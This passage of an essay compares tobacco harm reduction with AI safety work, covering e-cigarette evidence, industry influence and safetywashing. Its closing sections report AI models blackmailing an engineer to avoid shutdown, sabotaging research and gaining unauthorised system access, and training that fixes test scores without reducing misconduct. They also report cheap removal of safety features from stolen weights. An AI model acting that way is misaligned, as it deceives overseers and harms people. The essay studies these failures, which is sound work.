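Heated tobacco is a less certain case. In 2020 American regulators let Philip Morris International advertise that its IQOS device reduced exposure to harmful chemicals, but did not let it claim a lower risk of disease. That distinction was sensible after the experience with tar ratings.

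Small companies sold most of the early e-cigarettes. Cigarette manufacturers moved into the market from about 2012, and British American Tobacco now owns Vuse, one of the biggest brands. Many e-cigarettes still come from firms that have never made cigarettes, which matters when judging a seller's motives.

### Do e-cigarettes help people quit?

The best evidence on whether e-cigarettes help people quit smoking comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. The latest edition of its review, from August 2026, covers 80 trials with 29,861 adult smokers. Researchers randomly assigned the smokers to different aids and usually counted them as having quit only after at least six months without smoking. According to Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, about 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes succeed.

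| Compared with | Trials | People | Quitters per 100 in the comparison group | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, gum and similar products | 11 | 4,114 | 6 | High |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 7 | 1,918 | 6 | Moderate |
| Counselling alone or no help | 11 | 7,214 | 5 | Low |

The first comparison is the most useful, because smokers who get patches also get nicotine and know they are receiving real treatment. CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* (2026) gives the ratio between the two quit rates as 1.61, with a margin of error from 1.23 to 2.12. The previous edition, Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues' *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), found a similar ratio of 1.55 from nine trials.

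Industry money does not explain the finding. Of the 75 studies that reported their funding, 8 disclosed support from tobacco or vaping companies, and removing those 8 did not change the conclusions. Cancer Research UK, a charity, paid for the review. Six reviewers had worked on trials in the review, but they did not judge their own studies.

Mutukula, Gagne-Hatfield and Dunbar (2026), in *Narrative Review of Novel Nicotine-Delivery Systems and Emerging Pharmaceuticals for Tobacco Cessation*, credit e-cigarettes and snus with only a limited benefit for quitting. An overview of 14 earlier reviews, also titled *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, found that all 21 pooled comparisons favoured nicotine e-cigarettes, but some of the reviews drew on the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Both descriptions fit Cochrane's numbers. The advantage over patches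 is well established, but about nine in ten people who try to quit with an e-cigarette do not succeed.

Many of them also keep vaping. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) reports that 54% of people who used e-cigarettes to stop smoking were still using them at six months. That is several times the share who quit smoking, so many were probably both vaping and smoking.

The trials are reassuring about short-term safety. Lindson and colleagues estimated that 31 in every 100 people had some unwanted effect whether they used e-cigarettes or products such as patches, most often a sore throat or mouth, headache, cough or nausea. But there is little evidence beyond about two years, and smoking takes decades to cause most of its deaths, so any slow damage from vaping would not have shown up yet.

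### Young people who never smoked

Clinical trials give e-cigarettes to adults who smoke, but shops also sell them to people who have never smoked. More than 65% of American vapers aged 18 to 24 have never smoked cigarettes, according to *Vaping cessation interventions*. Among vapers aged 65 or over, more than 95% smoke or used to smoke.

The figure for young adults is worrying, but it does not show that most of them would have avoided nicotine without vapes, since some might have smoked instead. Jha (2020) says in *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* that e-cigarettes appear to have sped up the decline in smoking among younger adults, and that the most notable risk of e-cigarettes is addiction among young people.

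American school surveys fit both parts of that judgement. In 2019, 27.5% of high-school students had vaped in the past month, up sharply from a few years earlier. By 2024 the figure had dropped to 7.8%, and only 1.7% had smoked a cigarette in the past month. Smoking fell in the years after vaping peaked, when it should have risen if vaping had led large numbers of teenagers on to cigarettes. It might still have fallen further without vapes.

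How much youth vaping would cancel the benefit to smokers depends on how harmful vaping is and how often it leads to smoking. Suppose a year of vaping does a twentieth of the harm of a year of smoking. One smoker who switches completely then prevents as much harm as 19 new vapers add. If vaping does a fifth of the harm, the number falls to four. If vaping does a twentieth of the harm but one in every 20 new vapers takes up cigarettes as a result, about ten new vapers would cancel the gain from one switcher.

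These sums count everyone's harm equally. Many people would object that a 15-year-old who takes up vaping should not have to bear a risk so that a 50-year-old can quit smoking. The sums also leave out addiction itself, even though over half of daily vapers say they want to stop.

### Sweden and snus

Sweden has the longest experience with a safer tobacco product, snus. Snus makers there adopted a voluntary standard called Gothiatek, which limits nitrosamines, a group of cancer-causing chemicals in tobacco. Kozlowski and Abrams call the long-term Scandinavian evidence that snus reduced harm "rigorous and convincing".

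The most informative Swedish evidence is the comparison between men and women. Daily smoking among men fell from 40% in 1976 to 15% in 2002, while many men took up snus. Far fewer women used snus, and their daily smoking fell only from 34% to 20%. Lung cancer rates also improved more among men. About one Swedish adult in 20 now smokes daily, among the lowest rates in Europe.

Snus does not explain all of Sweden's record. Swedish women, like women elsewhere, took up smoking later than men, so their lung cancer rates would have lagged behind men's even without snus. Sweden also taxed cigarettes and restricted smoking indoors. Still, this record makes it hard to argue that a widely used nicotine product must keep people smoking.

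It may have helped that Swedish Match, the main snus company, sold its cigarette business in 1999. After that, every smoker who switched to snus was a potential new customer. Philip Morris International, one of the world's largest cigarette manufacturers, bought the company in 2022 and now owns Sweden's leading snus brands. The European Union bans the sale of snus in every member state except Sweden.

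### The cost of refusing safer products

People who favour these products argue that health officials have drawn too broad a lesson from the low-tar cigarette. Kozlowski and Abrams think that justified anger at the industry led American tobacco control to treat all tobacco as equally bad. From 1987, packets of smokeless tobacco carried a warning that the product was "not a safe alternative to cigarettes". This was true, but a smoker could easily take it to mean that switching would make no difference. A Surgeon General's report for children included the question of whether smokeless tobacco was safer than cigarettes, with the answer "NO WAY!"

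Jha estimates that people who start smoking young and never quit lose at least ten years of life on average, and that those who stop before 40 avoid nearly all of the added risk. By Cochrane's figures, 20,000 to 40,000 more people would succeed if a million smokers tried to quit with e-cigarettes instead of patches. If these extra quitters were all under 40 and never smoked again, they would gain roughly 200,000 to 400,000 years of life in total. The real gain would be smaller but still large, because some quitters are older, some relapse, and vaping may do damage of its own.

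That is why John Britton, an epidemiologist at the University of Nottingham, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated review looking at vaping for smoking cessation* (2026) that stop-smoking services should promote vaping. On this view, a rule like Australia's, which restricts vape sales to pharmacies but lets corner shops sell cigarettes, protects the more dangerous product from competition.

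### How the industry gets a seat in policy

Opponents reply that cigarette companies have often offered to be part of the solution, and that internal documents show why. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. It shows that companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work. They promoted the codes to head off binding rules and to gain credibility with governments and access to them. The industry's programmes to discourage teenage smoking had a similar purpose, and they either had no effect on teenagers or made more of them smoke.

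Public bodies have often invited the companies to take part, for sensible reasons. When the US National Cancer Institute set out to develop a less hazardous cigarette, it put cigarette makers on the planning committee because they had expertise the institute lacked and would have to manufacture the cigarette, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts.

*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes a similar episode, drawing on company documents released in court cases. While an Institute of Medicine committee was preparing its 2001 report on tobacco, Philip Morris argued to the committee that it should hear from everyone with a stake in the matter, and the committee invited several companies to present. The companies were pleased with the report and planned to use its principles for regulation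 to press for the rules they wanted. This shows that even a sound report can be useful to the companies it concerns, though it doesn't show that the committee's conclusions were wrong.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World revived many of the suspicions that surrounded the 1954 council. In 2017, Philip Morris International promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the world's tobacco treaty while working at the World Health Organization (WHO). The Foundation called itself independent. Unlike the old council, it paid for research on smoking and how to end it. WHO refused to work with it and urged governments to do the same. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, from a University of Bath research group that monitors the industry, reports that some researchers failed to declare the Foundation's grants and that journals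 retracted papers as a result.

The organisation now calls itself Global Action to End Smoking and still operates on money from Philip Morris, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*. In 2024 it gave $127,308 to the owner of Filter, a magazine that supports safer nicotine products.

### Article 5.3 and the 2025 treaty conference

Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty, the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, requires member countries to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines that the members later adopted call the conflict between the industry's interests and public health "fundamental and irreconcilable", according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption, nicotine addiction* (2025). The same paper accuses the industry of using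 unproven claims of harm reduction to market new products and escape regulation.

Article 5.3 restricts who may influence the rules but does not specify what the rules should be. A country can refuse to consult cigarette companies and still decide vapes should be legal. In practice, people confuse the two questions because anyone who says vaping is safer than smoking is making a claim the companies also make.

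This happened at the treaty's most recent conference, in Geneva in November 2025. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, reports that 160 parties took part and debated two competing draft decisions. Brazil's draft encouraged countries to do more to prevent nicotine addiction. The draft from Saint Kitts and Nevis was closer to the industry's position, and campaigners gave its delegation a mock prize, the Dirty Ashtray Award. After many hours the delegates could not agree, and they postponed the matter until the next conference, in Yerevan in 2027.

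Each side blamed the other for distorting the meeting. Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a public-health organisation, said industry influence over the make-up of national delegations was "a bit out of control". Filter's *“Ugly” COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage* complained that the meeting had smeared harm reduction as an industry trick when the treaty lists it as part of tobacco control. That description of the treaty is correct, regardless of who funds Filter's owner.

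### Five tests

The cases so far suggest five questions to ask about any supplier that offers a safer version of a risky product, including the AI companies that some critics compare with cigarette makers.

1. Does people's real exposure to the danger fall? Low-tar cigarettes lowered the machine's reading and left smokers inhaling about as much as before.
2. Who measures it? Health officials could check needle exchange with their own blood tests, while the tobacco research council let the industry choose which questions scientists studied.
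3. Does the supplier profit from continued use? A needle volunteer earns nothing from the next injection, but a cigarette company earns money from the next pack.
4. Does the product replace continued use, or does it replace quitting? The same cigarette can help one smoker and harm another who was about to stop.
5. Does offering the product give the supplier influence over the rules? Voluntary codes and research grants did this for cigarette companies even when they did little for smokers.

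Smokers who switch completely to e-cigarettes reduce their exposure to harmful chemicals because they stop inhaling smoke. People who vape but keep smoking benefit much less, and may not benefit at all if they smoke as much as before.

Measurement is also better than it was for tar. Researchers without industry funding ran most of the trials, and the trials measure whether smokers quit, so manufacturers have little room to design a vape that scores well on the test but fails in use. This independence needs protecting. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* cites a 2017 review of papers in a toxicology journal. The review found that 76% of the papers with industry-affiliated authors drew conclusions favourable to the industry and none drew unfavourable ones.

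E-cigarettes fail the profit test because every company that sells them profits if its customers keep vaping. The failure is worse when the seller also makes cigarettes. A firm that sells only vapes gains when a smoker gives up cigarettes, but a cigarette company may lose a cigarette sale each time it sells a vape. It can do better if its customers use both, or if people who would have quit nicotine keep buying it in another form.

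Whether e-cigarettes replace smoking depends on the user. In the trials, they helped more smokers quit than patches did, so among adults who want to stop smoking, they mostly replace cigarettes. But some of those adults keep vaping when they would otherwise have quit nicotine entirely, and teenagers who vape but would never have smoked aren't replacing cigarettes at all.

The influence test is the one cigarette companies fail most clearly, and an independent vape maker can fail it too if it uses its product to lobby against sensible rules. But a government can deal with influence separately from the product. In 2023 the British government, which is bound by Article 5.3 of the treaty, announced a plan to give a million smokers in England free vaping kits to help them quit.

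## Who compares AI safety work to public health, and what do they argue?

People compare AI safety work to public health for different purposes. Some people who secure AI systems cite needle exchange to argue that their own work is morally defensible. Critics of AI companies cite the history of cigarette research to explain why they distrust the companies' scientists. Others are more concerned about lawmakers, who have to rely on evidence that the industry largely produces. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support another, since honest researchers can work for a company that misleads the public, and a government can adopt bad rules at the urging of an honest company.

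### Clean needles and self-improving AI

The defence of AI security work as harm reduction draws on a needle exchange in Philadelphia. In the early 1990s members of ACT UP, an AIDS campaign group, began handing out clean needles in the Kensington district, although the law treated needles as drug paraphernalia. Their programme became a charity, Prevention Point, and the city exempted it from the law. Volunteers could take part without approving of heroin, as long as they expected that people would go on injecting it.

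Some people who work on AI security reason the same way about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI researchers. Someone can believe that no company should attempt this and still expect companies to do it. In that case, it would be better if hackers could not steal the models and the models could not escape the company's control. On this view, doing this security work does not mean endorsing self-improving AI, just as handing out syringes does not mean endorsing heroin use.

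The defence depends on a forecast that the companies would go ahead without the help. Volunteers who handed out clean needles hardly needed a forecast, because people had already been injecting heroin for decades. Managers at AI companies plan years ahead and can take expected help into account. Even a correct forecast might not fully absolve the engineer. In Krieger's example, a gun seller is complicit even though the murderer could have bought the gun next door, and an engineer who thinks self-improving AI is wrong is in a similar position.

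### The Samaritan's dilemma

Critics of this defence suspect that companies press ahead partly because they expect other people to make the work safe. A company can then spend its own money on moving faster and leave safety to people who care too much to ignore the dangers.

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan called this kind of situation the Samaritan's dilemma. The Samaritan prefers to help a person in need whatever that person does. That person knows this, and so has less reason to avoid being in need. The Samaritan might do better by refusing in advance, but nobody believes the refusal, because the Samaritan will want to help once the need arises.

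To see how this could apply to AI, suppose a project is worth 10 to a company. The company expects to lose 15 to theft and sabotage without outside help on security, and 4 with it.

| | Outsiders help | Outsiders refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | Company gains 6, public harm is 70 | Company loses 5, public harm is 100 |
| Company does not build | No gain, no harm | No gain, no harm |

Once the company is building, the outsiders can cut public harm from 100 to 70, so they help. The company expects their help, so it builds. If the outsiders could commit in advance to refusing, the company would not build and there would be no harm.

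The conclusion would reverse if the company expected to lose only 8 without help. It would still gain 2 overall and would build anyway, so refusing to help would raise public harm from 70 to 100. The dilemma arises only when the project is worthwhile for the company with help but not without it.

In practice, a refusal might make a project less likely without stopping it. Let *r* be the fraction by which help cuts the harm if the company builds, and *p* the fraction by which refusing cuts the chance that it builds. Expected harm is then proportional to 1 − *r* if people help and 1 − *p* if they refuse. Refusing does more good only if

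*p* > *r*.

This is the break-even rule for total harm in another form, because help that makes a project more likely increases the amount of a dangerous activity while making it safer. If security work would cut the project's harm by 30%, refusing to do it lowers the expected harm only if the refusal makes the project more than 30% less likely.

The needle defence assumes that *p* is close to zero, which is surely true for a single engineer. But *r* is also close to zero for a single engineer, because one person can neither stop a company nor secure it. The comparison therefore depends on which of the two is larger.

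A company cares most about losses it would bear itself. It would lose a lot if its model were stolen, so free help against theft could well encourage it to build. Work that stops strangers from using a model to make a weapon mainly protects the public, so it encourages the company less, unless a court or regulator would otherwise have made the company pay for the damage. The Samaritan's dilemma is therefore a greater problem for security work than for some other safety work, even though the Philadelphia comparison was meant to defend security work.

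Two features of the AI industry weaken the objection. First, AI companies pay their security staff, whereas Buchanan's Samaritan gives help away, so an employee who resigns makes security somewhat more expensive but does not end a subsidy. Charities and government institutes that test models for free are closer to Buchanan's Samaritan. Second, a company that expects its rivals to build anyway has more to lose by waiting and may accept large security losses to keep up. Both features make *p* smaller, but nobody has a good estimate of how small.

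### Cigarette scientists and Anthropic's fellows

The cigarette comparison came up in a 2025 dispute over a fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The fellowship trains people in safety research, and a critic objected that two papers from a recent round, about a third of that round's output, were not mainly about safety.

One of them, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that AI models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason about it for longer. The other, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, presented a way to train models without correct answers supplied by people, which could help a company build more capable models. It reported better results on TruthfulQA, a test that asks about common misconceptions, so a model can improve its score by knowing more without becoming more honest.

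Defenders of the fellowship answered that research often changes direction. They also argued that an occasional paper helping capabilities matters little when companies invest perhaps 30 times as much in capabilities as in safety.

Critics then questioned the researchers' motives. They said people would naturally be suspicious of scientists employed by a tobacco company to study cigarette safety, and that AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in more capable models. Defenders replied that the tobacco scientists had not joined the industry out of concern about smoking, whereas many AI safety researchers had worried about the dangers of AI for years before joining a company, and work with colleagues who had done the same. If such researchers publish something useless, the defenders argued, an honest mistake is a simpler explanation than a corrupted motive.

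That point is reasonable for the senior researchers who choose and supervise the projects, but less convincing for the fellows. Anthropic tells applicants that they do not need a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning. The company clearly does not require a long record in the field, though applicants without one may still have worried about AI for years. It also reports that over 35% of past fellows went on to work there full-time, so the sponsor is a likely future employer for many of them.

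The history of tobacco research gives a better reason to doubt that sincerity is enough. The industry's research council did not need to change its scientists' minds about smoking, because it could choose which projects to fund.

The AI companies compare well here, because Anthropic's fellows study how AI models go wrong, whereas the tobacco council avoided studying tobacco smoke. In *Subliminal Learning*, fellows and their colleagues showed that a model trained on strings of numbers written by another model can pick up that model's preferences, and even its harmful tendencies. The effect appeared when the two models started from the same base. AI companies often train models on the output of other models, so the finding was inconvenient for the industry.

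Defenders also argued that if safety research at Anthropic were mostly for show, some of the researchers would have resigned and said so. Critics thought the lack of such resignations proved little. Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms into some departing employees' agreements, although it later said it would not enforce them. The best-known tobacco whistleblowers came forward only in the 1990s, about forty years after the industry first promised to pay for research.

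### Does safetywashing require intent?

The critics suspected safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety work when it mainly serves a company's image or products. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing* by analogy with greenwashing, although one reader remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. His main AI example was a start-up that wanted to train models to operate every programming interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but he had not spoken to anyone who worked there.

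Scholl did not think all greenwashing was cynical. He suspected that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels do the environment a little good, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. He also suspected that hotels would care less if water and power were cheaper.

In the fellowship dispute, some defenders took the word "safetywashing" as an accusation of deliberate deceit, and so as an attack on researchers they knew to be sincere. The critics denied accusing anyone of deliberate deceit. They argued that most people who produce misleading research have persuaded themselves that it is good, and that a company's incentives can shape a researcher's judgement without the researcher noticing. On this account, research is safetywashing when its errors consistently favour the company's income or reputation.

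That definition at least suggests a test. If a research group's errors had nothing to do with the company's interests, about half would favour the company. The chance that nine or more out of ten would favour it is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. But even that pattern would not show that money had biased anyone's judgement. People who already think that a careful company should build powerful AI are more likely to take a job at one, and they would make the same errors without being paid. The test also requires agreement about what counts as an error, and the two sides could not agree about two papers.

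A 2024 paper on AI benchmarks, also titled *Safetywashing*, does not consider motives. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. The researchers combined models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of general capability, chosen to account for as much of the variation between models as possible. They then looked at how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with this measure. For many safety benchmarks, general capability explained most of the variation in scores.

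If the correlation between a safety score and general capability is 0.9, for instance, capability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in the safety score. A company could then raise its safety score just by building a more capable model, so the score is poor evidence that the company did separate safety work. The score may still measure something real, because a more capable model can be safer in some ways, such as misunderstanding fewer instructions.

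Researchers can also mislead themselves. One of Scholl's readers left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later concluded that they had done it to look useful, with only a strained idea of how the work would make AI safer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign organisation, recommended that researchers who present a paper as reducing catastrophic risk attach a questionnaire explaining how it does so. Another reader predicted that researchers would rush through it just before the deadline, as psychology students do with ethics forms. One of Hendrycks's employees replied that a bad written explanation at least gives critics something specific to criticise.

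American law treats intent differently depending on what is at stake. Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling against the cigarette companies was a finding of fraud, which requires an intent to deceive, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading advertisement without showing that anyone meant to mislead. This distinction also makes sense for AI. Intent matters when deciding whether to blame a researcher, but someone who relies on a worthless safety claim is in the same danger whether or not its author believed it.

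### Industry money and the demand for proof

Other writers compare the AI industry with tobacco companies because of its influence over science as a whole. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made the comparison at length in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a Philip Morris scheme to recruit scientists who would question the dangers of second-hand smoke.

The Abdallas argue that funding research makes a large technology company look responsible, gives it influence over decisions and events at the universities it funds, affects which questions scientists choose, and helps it find academics who are already sympathetic. None of this requires anyone to falsify a result. For example, a company that funds 50 researchers with a range of honest views can invite the five most agreeable to speak to legislators.

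The Abdallas also examined the careers of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. *Smokescreen*, an essay in AI Frontiers (Hiscott, 2025), reports their finding that 88% of the AI faculty and 97% of those working on ethics had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. The percentages leave out academics whose funding the Abdallas could not trace. They also count an internship ten years ago the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory today, and they don't measure how many researchers changed their conclusions because of their ties to the industry.

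Hiscott adds that papers written entirely by industry researchers are about 73% more likely to be highly cited than papers written entirely by academics. Influence is again only one possible explanation, since companies also have far more computing power than universities and can run experiments that academics cannot afford. The effect on policy may be the same either way, because the best-known findings about AI will tend to be ones that a company was willing to fund and publish.

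In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence but argue that if regulators wait for a high standard of proof, they will neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

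Hiscott makes a similar case and recommends independent research institutes, registration of models with a government body, and reports on risks and what developers have done about them. She calls these process regulations because they govern how a company works rather than what it may sell. She also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

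Green knew the tactic first-hand, but his remark is too sweeping to guide policy. Health officials acted without proof when they recommended low-tar cigarettes, and the advice did smokers little or no good. Hiscott's proposals are less open to this objection, because a requirement to report test results imposes a relatively light burden if the danger turns out to be small, and it helps governments find out how large the danger is.

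Hiscott accepts that the tobacco parallel has limits, since some leaders of AI companies openly discuss the dangers of what they are building. She mentions the cynical explanation that they want regulators to see them as the only people able to solve the problem, but she does not insist on it.

### Hiding the danger or advertising it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a November 2025 interview with the American television programme 60 Minutes that AI companies needed to talk about the risks of their technology. Otherwise, he warned, they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew about dangers and neither disclosed nor prevented them.

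In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes almost the opposite charge. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. Cigarette companies said that more research was needed before anyone could blame their product, and he notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued something similar in a 2026 court case about addictive design. He argues that AI executives have found a better method, which is to warn that AI could one day destroy civilisation. This warning, he says, makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and the companies look indispensable.

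Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and some other executives signed a call to pause training of the most powerful models, and Kayser-Bril says that none of them kept to it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that statement's words in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped to write. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

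Musk's conduct fits this account well, since he registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. The rest of the case is weaker. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed the call for a pause, so they broke no promise by ignoring it. The EU's 2024 AI Act also placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to address the kind of large-scale risks that Kayser-Bril considers a distraction. If the companies raised those risks to avoid regulation, they partly failed.

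The idea also came from people outside the companies, who had no chatbots to sell. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute about 25 years ago, and to academics such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was writing about the danger in 2003. An industry can still profit from a warning that began elsewhere, and Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, argues that AI companies do. It describes a sales pitch in which a company warns of catastrophe, presents itself as the responsible developer, and concludes that it must build the technology before someone worse does.

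If critics treat a company's silence about danger as concealment and its warnings as marketing, its statements can no longer count in its favour. Hiscott and Kayser-Bril both distrust the industry, but their accounts would lead a legislator to different conclusions. Hiscott thinks it is a mistake to wait for proof of serious future harms, while Kayser-Bril thinks the industry wants attention to go to unproven future harms.

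An AI executive can speak freely about extinction in general terms while the company withholds an embarrassing test of its latest model. The cigarette companies' worst concealment also concerned specific results, such as Philip Morris's evidence that smokers compensated for weaker cigarettes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts of one company, so they cannot show how common the practice is, but they describe the kind of secrecy that Amodei warned about.

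The laws a company supports or opposes are also more informative than its warnings. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This law is binding, unlike the voluntary codes that cigarette companies used to avoid regulation. But Anthropic already published a safety plan, so it gave up little by supporting a law that required one.

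## Does making AI models safer work like a clean needle or like a cigarette filter?

It depends on the kind of safety work. Protecting a model from theft is most like handing out clean needles, because it blocks a route to harm that security engineers understand. Alignment training is more like a low-tar cigarette, because it reduces misconduct in tests, but nobody knows how much of the improvement will last as models become more capable. Tests for dangerous abilities are like the smoking machines used to measure tar, because testing a model does not make it safer.

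Ordinary cigarette filters probably did lower smokers' risk somewhat, so a critic who shows that alignment training resembles a filter has not shown that the training is useless.

### Four kinds of safety work

The table applies the five tests for suppliers of safer products. For an AI company, the equivalent of quitting is deciding not to build a model or not to release it.

| | Protecting models from theft | Safeguards against misuse | Alignment training | Tests for dangerous abilities |
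|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does exposure to danger fall? | Yes, where the danger is a thief | Yes, except from very persistent users | Yes for some known faults, unknown for future models | Only if someone acts on the result |
| Who can measure it? | Hired attackers, in part | Outside testers | Mainly the developer | Developers and outside testers |
| Does the company profit? | Yes, it protects a valuable asset | Somewhat, by avoiding scandal | Yes, it improves the product | Little |
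| Can it replace holding back? | Yes, if theft was the reason to wait | Yes, if misuse was the reason | Yes, if unreliability was the reason | Yes, if a pass becomes permission to release |
| Does it bring influence over the rules? | Little | Some | Some | A lot, if the company designs the tests |

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the company's knowledge and can also retrain it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites research in which a few hundred dollars and ordinary computers were enough to remove most of a language model's safety features. Stealing the weights therefore defeats the other safeguards too, and preventing the theft protects the public almost as directly as a sterile syringe protects its user.

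Whether security has worked is harder to check than whether someone has HIV. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not know that its security has failed. It can hire experts to attempt a theft, which tests one step on the way to harm, much as the New Haven researchers tested returned syringes. But the hired experts may be less capable than a foreign intelligence agency. Security also doesn't prevent harm from the company's own use of its model or from models that other developers give away.

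Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs to detect them. The route to harm is again clear: someone asks for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the model provides it. Outside testers can measure how well the safeguards work by trying to get past them and counting how often they succeed.

If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If it stops 99.9%, the chance is about 10%. The same formula explains why needle exchange does less against hepatitis C than against HIV. A company can lower these odds by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but it can't do that once they have their own copy of the weights.

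Training that makes a model more helpful can also make misuse easier. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI first trained GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, only to be as helpful as possible. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, this early version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI then trained the model to avoid harmful answers, and never released the early version. Both rounds of training used the same method and made the model do more of what somebody wanted, but only the second made it safer for the public.

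Alignment training also addresses harm that no user asks for, and part of this danger has already appeared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security testing, after a misconfiguration at another firm had connected them to the internet. Anthropic was running the models without their usual cyber safeguards. It blamed its operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Alignment researchers worry most about a system capable enough to deceive or overpower the people in charge of it, and nobody has been able to test a remedy on such a system. With needles, by contrast, health officials could study the epidemic they were trying to stop.

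The value of tests for dangerous abilities depends on what people do with the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its two newest models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI launched both on 17 November 2026 despite these ratings, so the public's protection depends on how well the safeguards against misuse work.

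Such tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Completing a hard hacking task shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time.

On influence over the rules, *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is a close reading of 75 safety documents from three leading AI companies. It argues that the documents present the companies as responsible guardians of the technology while leaving it unclear who is accountable, and that this limits outside oversight. A close reading can identify what the companies want readers to think, but it doesn't measure whether any legislator was persuaded.

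### Training a model to pass the test

The closest AI parallel to the misleading tar readings comes from experiments at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Each dilemma gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers averaged results from three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

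They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This had surprisingly little effect, even on the tests the examples resembled. They then changed the examples so that the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values, and misconduct fell much further. Finally, they tried examples in which the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

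| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (millions of tokens) | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with reasons and more examples | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The last two methods look equally good in the table, although one needed 28 times as much text. They differed when the researchers ran separate automated audits for many kinds of misconduct in other situations. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in these audits, whereas the model trained on giving advice had the best overall result.

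In Anthropic's experiment, the test score improved by about 95%, but the audit results did not improve. This gap is larger than the one for tar, where the official figure fell by 44% but a steady smoker's intake fell by at most about 16%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the kind of training used in the experiment is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

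Anthropic had already used the method in two products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on the test-like dilemmas.

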